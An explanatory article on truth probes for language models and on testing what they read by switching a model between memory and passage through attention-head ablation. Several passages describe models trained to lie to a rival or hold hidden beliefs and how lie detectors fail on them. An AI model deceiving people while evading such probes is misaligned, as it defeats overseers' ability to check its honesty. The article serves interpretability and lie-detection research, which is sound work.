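# Switching a language model between memory and passage to test what a truth probe reads

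## Truth probes and passages that contradict a model's memory

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores statements as true or false from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Most truth probes are linear, which means they measure how far the activations lie along one fixed direction, called the truth direction. They often separate true from false very well on simple factual statements. Researchers hope to use them to find out what a model has learned even when its output is wrong, but whether this works depends on what the truth direction tracks.

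Suppose a model learned in training that Paris is the capital of France. A user gives it a passage that reads "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital of France. The model may give the memory answer, Paris, which is its answer when it sees no passage, or the passage answer, London. A question paired with a passage that contradicts the memory answer is a conflict item. The source in use is whichever of memory or passage the output follows on a given run. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses the field's terms: parametric knowledge for what training encoded in the model's weights, contextual knowledge for what the prompt supplies, and context-memory conflict for a clash between them.

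A truth probe applied to the France item will score both "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is London". Those scores could depend on the fact stored in the model's memory, the passage's claim, or the answer the model is about to give.

### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector in a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. For a single position, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at layer n as

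hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + aₙ + fₙ

where h is the residual stream, a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its feed-forward block. An attention head brings information from the current and earlier positions into the current one. A feed-forward block transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

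Capitals are a convenient example because researchers have traced some of the parts involved in recalling them. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two attention heads that appear to carry the country's name to the final position, where the model predicts the city. One also seems to turn country names into capitals on the way. In the France item, "London" appears a few tokens before the final position, so attention heads can bring it there too, and the two answers compete in one vector.

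*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which a model's components, such as heads and blocks, pass information across layers and positions. Recording the stream at one position and layer therefore captures everything that later layers will receive from that position. For the same reason, a researcher can intervene by altering the stream, or one component's contribution to it, and letting the remaining layers run as usual.

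### Fitting and scoring a truth probe

To fit a probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values, runs each one through the model, and records the residual stream x at a chosen layer and token position. The choice of position matters. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses activations at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. It reports that activations at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

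The commonest probe is logistic regression. It has a direction θ and an offset b, and it turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot product θ·x multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, which gives a single number for how far x lies along θ. The function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. With labels y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false, fitting means choosing θ and b to minimise

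−Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

over all the statements, usually with a penalty on large values of θ.

A second method needs no optimisation. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and the average of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Once the data are centred, the probe is p(x) = σ(θ·x), which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe. They prefer it to logistic regression because logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates the two classes, and this boundary can tilt away from the truth direction when another feature in the data overlaps with that direction.

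To test the difference, they gave LLaMA-2 models false statements about the meaning of Spanish words, added each probe's direction to the activations, and measured how far the model's preference for the label "TRUE" over "FALSE" moved towards its value for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with both probes fitted on statements about cities and their negations, the difference-of-means direction moved the preference 85% of the way and the logistic regression direction moved it 33%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 81% and 61%. Yet the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so probes with similar accuracy can find directions that play quite different roles in the model's computation.

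Both methods need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which doesn't. It writes out a yes-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The two versions amount to a statement and its negation, so exactly one is true. The method first subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" versions and of the "No" versions from their respective groups, to stop the probe from simply detecting the word "Yes". It then searches for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with a penalty for giving both one half. This procedure doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the researcher has to settle the sign by other means.

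Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Draw one true and one false statement at random, and write s for the probe's score:

AUROC = P(s(true) > s(false)) + ½ P(s(true) = s(false))

An AUROC of 1 means that every true statement outscores every false one, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones. Such a probe still carries information, because reversing its sign changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, warns against treating a value near zero as proof that a model has lost or hidden the truth. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change it.

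There is decent evidence that these directions belong to the model and are not an artefact of fitting the probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B after replacing its weights with random ones, and got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0. The directions are more robust in some models than in others. Bao and colleagues also fitted probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 (chance) as a success. The probes succeeded on all six topics for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and on none for Llama-2-7B.

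*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a model trained to predict text would develop a truth direction. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer toy transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line. If large models learn in the same way, the truth direction might depend on stored facts. But that is a guess from a very small model, and training to predict text could just as well favour a direction that takes the passage into account.

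### Building conflict items

The France item follows a template from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). Each prompt gives the wrong capital for a country in one sentence, then asks for that country's capital. The paper combined countries and capitals to make 62,992 such prompts. The models tested, from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, named one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time. Later tests need to account for the other answers, because when a model names neither Paris nor London, it is unclear whether it used memory or the passage. *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, discussed below, therefore sorts answers into three categories, including "other".

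Before showing the model a passage, the researcher has to establish its memory answer by asking the question alone. One correct reply is weak evidence, since the model may have guessed or the wording may have helped. *Task Matters* (2025) counts a fact as known only if the model gives the same answer under every variation of the prompt and rejects the contradicting alternative. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) keeps an item only if all the models in the study repeatedly answer it correctly from memory.

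Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the creation of contradicting passages. They took a passage containing the answer to a question and replaced every occurrence of the answer with another name. For example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany became one about the United States declaring war on Taiwan. The substitute should be the same type of thing as the original. Human graders found the substitute grammatical in 84% of passages when the types matched, and in 16% when they differed, such as when a date replaced a person.

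Longpre and colleagues kept questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage in view. A model can do that by reading the passage, so this filter doesn't show that it remembers the answer. For the France item, a memory test has to start with the question alone, to confirm that the model answers Paris, and only then add the passage with London in it.

Substitution can also leave behind details that fit the original answer, and this problem gets worse as passages get longer. An encyclopedia entry on the French capital with every "Paris" changed to "London" would still mention the Seine and the Eiffel Tower. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such leftover details explain a large disagreement in the literature. According to the paper, the models tested by Longpre and colleagues gave the answer from memory about 47% of the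 time, while models in a 2024 study that used fluent, purpose-written passages followed the passage about 96% of the time. The two studies also used different models, so coherence may not fully explain the difference. The leftover details are still a good reason to prefer a single plain sentence, or a passage written from scratch around the false answer.

When a plain sentence contradicting a model's memory comes before the question, recent models almost always follow the sentence. Jeripity Venkata found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 99.1% of items and GPT-5.5 on 98.4%. This makes truth probes harder to study, because ordinary runs produce many cases where the model gives the passage's answer, London, but hardly any where it gives the remembered answer, Paris, with the passage still in the prompt.

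### What ordinary statements cannot settle

When a researcher fits a probe on statements such as "The capital of France is Paris", with no passage, the stored fact, the correct answer and the answer the model would give are all Paris. A direction that tracked any one of these would reach the same high accuracy, a problem that Jayabahu calls aliasing.

Researchers can rule out some rival explanations of what a probe reads by choosing statements carefully. Marks and Tegmark worried that their probes might detect probable text, since true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Negation can reverse this relation. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. On negated statements about cities, truth and probability correlated at −0.63. Probes fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse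 than chance on datasets with this reversed relation, so the truth probes must have picked up something more than plausibility. But Marks and Tegmark also say that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". The statements also don't separate what is true from what the model has stored, because the researchers chose facts that the models were very likely to have learned.

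A conflict item separates some of the things a truth probe might be reading. In the France item, the passage now supports London, while Paris is still both the stored fact and the correct answer, so the item can't distinguish those two. If the model answers London, a high probe score for London could reflect either the passage's claim or the model's answer. If the model answers Paris, its answer matches the stored fact instead. Separating the model's answer from both the passage's claim and the stored fact requires both kinds of run on the same item, and a way to switch the model between them.

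### Why the text has to stay the same

The obvious way to switch a model between memory and passage is to change the prompt. Jeripity Venkata put one of two instructions before the same sentence contradicting the model's memory, either to answer only from the document or to use the model's own knowledge. Models followed the document nearly 100% of the time under the first instruction and between 6% and 71% of the time under the second, depending on the model. This controls the output tolerably well, but it is a flawed test of a truth probe because the two prompts contain different words, and the probe may be reacting to that difference.

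Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found evidence for that worry in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They measured how probe scores for a statement change with the sentences before it in Llama-2 and OLMo models. In some variants, they replaced a relevant premise with an unrelated one or with random characters. The scores often changed, even though neither the unrelated premise nor the random characters should affect whether the statement is true.

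Comparing a run with the passage to a run without it is no safer. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, computed the vector between true and false completions with and without a passage, in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and closer in direction in the middle layers, but they never lined up completely. On a dataset with matched sets of passages, those that contradicted the model's memory turned the vector further than those that agreed with it. A probe fitted without passages could therefore lose accuracy when a passage is added just because the vector has turned, whether the model then uses the passage or its memory.

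In an early test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most of their models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This counts against the idea that the probe merely tracks the output. However, the prefix changed the text as well as the answers, and its errors were about other questions, with no claim about the real one. A probe could be unaffected by such a prefix and still change its reading when a passage names London as the answer.

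An internal switch changes whether the model uses its memory or the passage by intervening on its activations, without changing the prompt. For instance, a researcher can disable particular attention heads or copy in activations from another run. For the France item, this gives one run in memory mode, where the model answers Paris, and one in passage mode, where it answers London. The researcher then applies a frozen probe, fitted beforehand and left unchanged, to both runs. The stored fact and the passage's claim are the same in each run, so a score that depends only on those should stay the same, while a score that depends on the source in use should change.

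The wording of the prompt cannot explain a difference between two such runs, but the intervention itself can. It alters the same residual stream that the probe measures, so a clumsy intervention could raise or lower the score even if the change of source had no effect on it.

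## What each reading of a truth direction predicts when the source is switched

Scoring several statements in each mode helps to separate the effect of a change of source from the side effects of the intervention.

### Six scores from one item

The test uses three statements for each conflict item. In the France item, one gives the memory answer, Paris, another gives the passage answer, London, and the third gives an answer that neither source supports, such as Rome. The researcher places each statement after the same passage and scores it in both memory mode and passage mode, which makes six scores per item. Each statement's wording is the same in both modes.

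For a related question, Jayabahu describes a clean design that holds the text fixed while forcing the behaviour. Jayabahu could not run it because the prompt fully determined the activations that the probe read. An internal switch removes that obstacle by changing the activations without changing the prompt.

The truth margin compares two of the scores within one mode. Writing s for the probe's score:

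margin = s(Paris) − s(London)

The margin shift compares the two modes:

shift = margin in memory mode − margin in passage mode

If the intervention adds the same amount to every score, the margin does not change. The shift also cancels any general tendency of the probe to score one city higher than another, because each statement appears in both modes.

Each reading of the truth direction now makes a different prediction:

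| What the direction tracks | Margin in memory mode | Margin in passage mode | Margin shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored fact | Positive | Positive | Zero |
| The passage's claim | Negative | Negative | Zero |
| The source in use | Positive | Negative | Positive |

Whichever source the model answers from, a direction that tracks the stored fact scores Paris higher, and one that tracks the passage's claim scores London higher. The margin between the two scores changes sign only if the direction tracks the source in use. If the margin doesn't change, that is evidence against this last reading only if the switch could have affected the activations that the probe reads.

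Schouten and colleagues similarly distinguished stored facts from claims in the text, but did not switch the model between them. They labelled a premise "correct" or "incorrect" and measured how the label changed the probe's score for the next statement. If a model accepts whatever the text asserts, labelling the premise "incorrect" should cancel or reverse its effect. If the model relies on its own assessment of the premise, the label should make no difference. They defined an error score for each expectation, and a probe that responds to premises at all cannot score zero on both. Their comparison provides no evidence about the source in use, though, because they did not control which source the model's output followed.

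### Directions that track more than one thing

A direction could respond to the stored fact, the passage and the source in use all at once. The simplest way to describe such a mixture is to add up their contributions:

s = k + a·M + b·P + g·U

Here M is 1 if the model's memory supports the statement and 0 if it doesn't. P and U are defined the same way for the passage and the source in use. The constant k is the score of a statement that nothing supports, and a, b and g are how much each kind of support adds to the score.

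The following figures are invented, with k = 0.1, a = 1.0, b = 0.3 and g = 1.5:

| | Memory mode | Passage mode |
|---|---|---|
| Score for Paris | k + a + g = 2.6 | k + a = 1.1 |
| Score for London | k + b = 0.4 | k + b + g = 1.9 |
| Score for Rome | k = 0.1 | k = 0.1 |
| Truth margin | a − b + g = 2.2 | a − b − g = −0.8 |

Subtracting one margin from the other removes a and b:

shift = (a − b + g) − (a − b − g) = 2g = 3.0

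Averaging the two margins removes g:

mean margin = a − b = 0.7

The shift measures how strongly the direction depends on the source in use, and the mean margin measures whether memory or the passage contributes more, regardless of which one the model is using.

The margin changes sign only when g is larger than the gap between a and b. If a were 2.0 in the example, the margins would be 3.2 and 0.2. Both are positive, as they would be for a pure stored-fact direction, but the shift is still 3.0. A researcher who checked only the signs would miss that the margin depends strongly on which source the model is using.

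The mean margin gives only the difference between a and b, and the four scores for Paris and London aren't enough to find either value. With k = 0.4, a = 0.7 and b = 0, those four scores stay the same, although the passage's claim now contributes nothing of its own. Only Rome's score changes, from 0.1 to 0.4. Given Rome's score, the researcher can find a by subtracting it from the score for Paris in passage mode (1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0), and b by subtracting it from the score for London in memory mode (0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3).

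These estimates of a and b are less reliable than the shift, because they compare statements about different cities. The probe might score Rome low for reasons unrelated to support. It helps to rotate the cities so that Rome is the third answer in some items and the passage answer in others.

With six scores and only four unknowns, we can also check the model. Rome should score the same in both modes, and Paris should fall by as much as London rises, which is 1.5 in the example. Suppose a direction tracks only the stored fact, with a = 2.0 and g = 0, and the intervention puts the language model in passage mode by weakening its recall of Paris. If recall drops by half, the margin falls from 2.0 to 1.0. The formula would then give g = 0.5, even though the direction doesn't depend on the source in use. The second check would catch this error because London's score would not have risen.

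These predictions apply to the raw score θ·x + b₀, where b₀ is the probe's offset, before the function σ turns it into a probability. Because σ flattens towards 0 and 1, equal changes in the raw score become unequal changes in probability. In the example, the probability for Paris would fall by 0.18 and the probability for London would rise by 0.27, so the additive model would seem to fail even though it holds exactly.

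### Items with a wrong memory

In the France item, Paris is both the stored fact and the correct answer. So if truth adds a separate amount c, we can measure only the sum a + c from this item.

Separating them requires items where the memory answer is wrong and the passage is right. Imagine a model that reliably gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a passage that correctly gives Canberra. The margin is still the memory answer's score minus the passage answer's score, so here it is s(Sydney) − s(Canberra). For directions that don't depend on the source in use, the predictions are the same in both modes:

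| What the direction tracks | Margin for France | Margin for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has stored | Positive | Positive |
| What is actually true | Positive | Negative |
| The passage's claim | Negative | Negative |

The Australia item alone would not be enough, because its passage's claim coincides with the truth. With both kinds of item, the mean margin is a + c − b for France and a − b − c for Australia, so half the difference between them is c. The shift is 2g for both.

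This calculation assumes that a, b and g are the same for right and wrong memories, which may not be true. A model's memory is probably weaker for many of its wrong answers than for its right ones, which would lower a for Australia and look like an effect of truth. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping only the wrong answers that the model gives every time. They can also use a passage that gives a different wrong answer. If memory supports Sydney and the passage supports Melbourne, any advantage of Canberra over Perth has to come from something other than those two sources.

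In a case like this, c can be above zero only if the activations contain evidence for Canberra that the model's answers don't reflect. A related experiment suggests that truth directions seldom pick up such evidence. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters answer maths questions and questions whose answers were actors' names. Each model then judged whether its own answers were correct. A direction that tracks correctness should score correct answers that the model rejected above incorrect answers that it endorsed. Lu fitted directions on one subject, using only correctness labels, and applied them to the other. In all eight comparisons, the incorrect answers that the model endorsed scored higher.

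Lu explains this with an additive model much like the one above, in which the usual truth direction is the sum of a correctness vector and a self-judgement vector. When correctness and self-judgement disagree, the ranking follows the longer vector. When the two vectors were fitted separately, the self-judgement vector transferred between subjects in every model, while the correctness vector always did worse than chance.

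Lu's experiment shows that a direction fitted on correct and incorrect answers can follow the model's judgement of its own answer when that judgement is wrong. It doesn't show that c is zero for conflict items, because the cases come from questions the models got right only some of the time, and a model's judgement of its own answer isn't the same as a stored fact.

### Changed belief or changed report

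If the test gives a large shift and the margin changes sign, the model may now be taking the passage as true, at least while it processes this prompt. Or it may still represent Paris as the capital and only be reporting what it read, with the truth direction tracking the report. The main objection to reading a shift as a change of belief is that both explanations predict the same six scores, since g covers either one.

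Two critiques of truth probes strengthen the objection. The first is *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023). They point out that a probe learns to predict labels, and that researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. Their examples include "true and commonly believed" and "believed by person X".

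The switch can rule out some of these rivals. "Commonly believed" favours Paris in both modes, so it can't explain a shift. It could still be mistaken for the stored fact, and telling the two apart would take errors peculiar to the model rather than popular misconceptions. "Believed by person X" is harder to rule out, because if X is the speaker whose answers the model is producing, the property changes with the source in use.

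Levinstein and Herrmann also showed that probes can learn the wrong property. They fitted small neural networks as probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA-30B, using affirmative statements. Depending on the layer, the probes classified 81% to 83% of unfamiliar scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Adding the affirmative scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the fitting data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%.

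Later results weaken this example, since Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on affirmative statements, also worked on negated ones in a larger model. The general argument still holds, because better data can rule out individual rival properties without ruling out all of them.

The second critique concerns methods that fit a truth direction without labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues. For each question, it minimises

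[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where x⁺ is the activation for the version answered "Yes" and x⁻ the one for the version answered "No". Now take any property h of a question that is either 0 or 1, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Both terms become zero, the lowest possible value. The property h could be "the true answer is Yes", "the passage supports Yes" or "the model is about to answer Yes", and the method has no reason to favour one over another. This doesn't prove that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that fitting will find it.

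Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews, each followed by a sentence stating that a character called Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two other unsupervised methods found directions that predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the text was about a company. Almost half of the probes fitted with contrast-consistent search then predicted her wrong answers, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Probes from the other two methods mostly predicted the right answers.

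A passage that names London resembles Alice's stated opinion, so a direction could track what the passage's author would say without tracking anything the model represents as true. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the direction in the first Alice result might simply detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer. The same could happen in the France item, where "London" is in both the passage and a statement, while "Paris" and "Rome" are only in the statements. Matching words could inflate b, but they are less of a problem for the shift because the words match equally in both modes.

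One reply is that these failures are specific to unsupervised methods. Farquhar and colleagues also fitted logistic regression with correct labels, and it worked well in all their experiments. This is a good reply to the Alice result, because labels about the reviews can rule out her randomly assigned opinion. It is less convincing for the source in use, because of the aliasing in ordinary factual statements. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what researchers think it knows.

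Jayabahu shows that a supervised probe can track what a model reports, even when the truth can still be decoded from the model's activations. In this experiment, a Gemma-2-9B model learned through reinforcement learning to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with the rival, which means it almost always scored conversations where the bit was 0 above those where it was 1. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may have read a copy of it from the prompt.

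Role-play creates a similar difficulty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when comparing correct and incorrect answers given under the same persona.

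However, the objection applies only if the margin changes sign. If the margin stays positive in passage mode, the probe scores Paris higher while the model answers London, which a direction that merely tracked the report could not do. If the margin does change sign, the probe can't be relied on to recover the stored answer while the model follows the passage, under either explanation. Schouten and colleagues similarly consider their own results valuable whoever the apparent beliefs belong to.

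### Testing whether the model uses the representation

To learn more about what a model believes, a researcher has to look beyond the probe's score. Levinstein and Herrmann give an analogy. A man accurately forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of his uncle, who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle trades on his own predictions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information from activations that the model uses differently or not at all.

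Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four requirements for a representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate where researchers expect the model to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a statement doesn't change its score. It should work the same way across subjects. The model should also use it to produce its output, as a person uses beliefs to decide what to do.

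The requirement of use is most relevant to the ambiguity between belief and report. After switching the model to the passage, a researcher could ask which river runs through the capital of France. If the model answers London when asked for the capital but Seine when asked for the river, the passage's claim hasn't carried over to the related question, which suggests that the model is only reporting the passage. Thames would be harder to interpret, because the model could have updated its view of France for the length of the prompt, which Herrmann and Levinstein allow for, or it could be treating the passage as fiction and answering consistently with it.

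In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs. As evidence that the models held these beliefs, Cooney checked their written reasoning and confirmed that the beliefs carried over to their behaviour on tasks outside the training data. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. So current probes are a poor guide to what a model believes, even when there is independent evidence of the belief.

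A more direct test is to change the representation and see what else changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper for walking in the rain, it was probably using that representation. In a similar experiment, Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's representation along the truth direction and found that the score of the statement that followed also changed. This suggests that the direction plays some part in how these models draw conclusions from the text.

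Steering results can also mislead. Jayabahu added both kinds of direction to the activations of a model instructed to deceive a rival, and counted truthful answers on trials where the secret bit was 1. With the direction that read the truth correctly, the rate of truthful answers ranged only from 37% to 52%, depending on the size and sign of the push. With the direction fitted on the ally alone, it ranged from 16% to 93%. The better truth probe therefore had less effect on behaviour. Because each push was the same on every trial, even a large effect could have come from a general bias towards answering 1, without the model using the truth at all.

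## Switching the source by removing attention heads

The earliest attempts to change a model's source without changing the prompt intervened on its attention heads. In the France item, some heads carry information favouring "Paris" to the final position, and others carry "London" there from the passage. Weakening one group should make the model give the other group's answer. This has worked well on questions about capitals. But the intervention might either leave both cities available inside the model and change which one it gives, or remove one of them. If it removes one, a truth probe could respond to the removal alone.

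### Scoring a head and removing it

At each position, an attention head gives the current and earlier positions non-negative attention weights that add up to 1. It uses these weights to average the positions' value vectors and maps the result into the residual stream. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

Write r for the vector that a head adds to the stream at the final position. In its last step, the model takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector u for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Because the stream is a sum of contributions, we can work out how much one head adds to the gap between the two answers (leaving aside a rescaling just before the last step):

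head score = u(Paris)·r − u(London)·r

A positive score means the head directly favours the memory answer. The score doesn't include the head's indirect effects through later layers. To measure those too, researchers alter the head's output, run the rest of the model and record how the probability of each answer changes.

Zero ablation, the crudest change, sets r to zero. Mean ablation replaces r with its average over many prompts. A head may add much the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on it. Zero ablation removes this constant part along with the information about France, while mean ablation keeps it. The choice of prompts matters because an average over questions about capitals still contains whatever the head contributes to naming a city. Scaling multiplies r by α. Values above 1 strengthen the head's contribution, 0 removes it, and negative values reverse it.

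### Single heads

Yu and colleagues scored all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B, using 100 prompts that the model answered from memory and 100 that it answered from the passage. They picked one head that favoured the memory answer and one that favoured the passage answer, then tried multiplying each by different values of α. The best result came from setting α to −0.7 on the memory head. Over the full set of prompts, passage answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%.

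Pushing the model towards its memory was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised memory answers only to 50%. That is unfortunate for testing truth probes, because recent models rarely enter memory mode on their own.

The memory head was also rather specialised. Yu and colleagues looked at the tokens that its weights promote most strongly and found many geographical terms, which suggested to them that the head handles geography rather than anything like truthfulness. When they applied the same interventions to a dataset of facts from many subjects, memory and passage answers both became less common, and invalid answers became more common.

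In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) found two late heads in GPT-2 small that favour the memory answer by lowering the logit of the passage's answer, not by raising the logit of the memory answer. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the passage's answer is "Google" and the memory answer is "Apple". The model gave the passage's answer a higher probability in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. The two heads attended mainly to the passage's answer and supplied about 70% of the total push toward the memory answer.

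Removing these two heads cut the rate of memory answers from about 4% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the passage answer by 5 raised that rate to 50%. The same change to three heads of Pythia-6.9B raised the rate from 30% to 50%. In the France item, a switch of this kind would produce Paris by suppressing London, without improving recall of Paris.

Removing attention heads would also leave about half the items unswitched. Ortu and colleagues found that unmodified models gave memory answers more often when the two candidate answers were similar words. A test that kept only the items that switch might therefore contain too many pairs that the model easily confuses.

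Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, replicated the main findings for the original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but not for a newer one. They first had to filter the prompts better. The prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model knew, but GPT-2 small answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly when the passage was absent.

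In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads were much less specialised. One head strongly favoured the passage answer, while support for the fact was spread across several. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the intervention was ineffective for subjects that were rare in the original dataset. When they replaced the repeated sentence at the end of the prompt with a question, the logit of the passage answer dropped markedly. This fits their suspicion that the models were partly just completing a repeated sentence.

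### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) first traced the remembered answer and the passage's answer through GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. They used questions about capitals that the model answered correctly from memory, and put a sentence naming the wrong city before each question.

Jin and colleagues divided the prompt into six parts, such as the country in the passage, the city in the passage and the final token. They then zeroed the output of the attention or feed-forward blocks on one part, five layers at a time. Zeroing early feed-forward blocks changed the prediction greatly, while zeroing late ones made little difference. Zeroing attention blocks had the largest effect at the final token, in the middle and late layers. They also checked which token each block's output favoured at that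 position. Attention blocks favoured the model's eventual answer far more often than feed-forward blocks did, mostly in layers 24 to 48.

Next, they stopped the final token from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. Information from the question reached the final token first, in the early to middle layers, and information from the passage followed. For items where the model answered from memory, blocking attention to the city in the passage made the memory answer more likely, as expected, but blocking attention to the country made it less likely. So in the France item, the word "France" in the passage would help the model recall Paris, even though the same sentence names London.

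The passages in conflict items should not contain the memory answer. When Jin and colleagues added a second sentence that gave the correct capital, GPT-2 XL chose the correct answer 97.6% of the time, but at the final token it was copying the answer from the prompt and no longer retrieving it through the country's name. In a test of truth probes, this would look like memory mode even though the model was still reading the answer from the passage.

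To find the responsible heads, Jin and colleagues estimated how sensitive each answer was to each head's output. They called the top 5% for the memory answer memory heads and the top 5% for the passage answer context heads. Each group's outputs tended to favour its own answer. They proposed that conflicts arise where the information from the two groups merges.

This estimate can mix up the effects of different heads, so they used path patching to choose which heads to remove. Scoring one head for its part in the passage answer takes three runs:

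1. Run the original prompt and record the output of every head.
2. Replace "London" in the passage with a meaningless placeholder, run the model again and record the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt with every head fixed at its output from step 1, except the head being scored, which gets its output from step 2.

The score compares the gap between the two answers before and after the replacement:

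context score = [P(London) − P(Paris)] in step 1 − [P(London) − P(Paris)] in step 3

A high score means that London loses much of its lead over Paris when this one head has no information about the city in the passage. The other heads are fixed, so they can't compensate for the change or pass it on. The score for the memory answer uses the placeholder in place of "France" in both the passage and the question, and swaps Paris and London in the formula.

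To make a model use its memory, Jin and colleagues zeroed the heads with the lowest memory scores, which work against the memory answer. To make it use the passage, they zeroed the heads with the lowest context scores. Removing 5% of the heads (60 in GPT-2 XL) usually worked well. The table gives averages over eight models on the questions about capitals. The figures for other answers are 100% minus the two reported rates.

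| | Memory answer | Passage answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.7% | 50.3% | 0.0% |
| Heads removed to favour memory | 93.7% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Heads removed to favour the passage | 7.8% | 88.8% | 3.4% |

This switches the source far better than the single heads of Yu and colleagues, particularly towards memory. It also worked better than a written instruction to ignore the passage and answer from memory. That instruction lowered memory answers to an average of 20.8%. Most of these models were not trained to follow instructions, so newer models might respond to it better.

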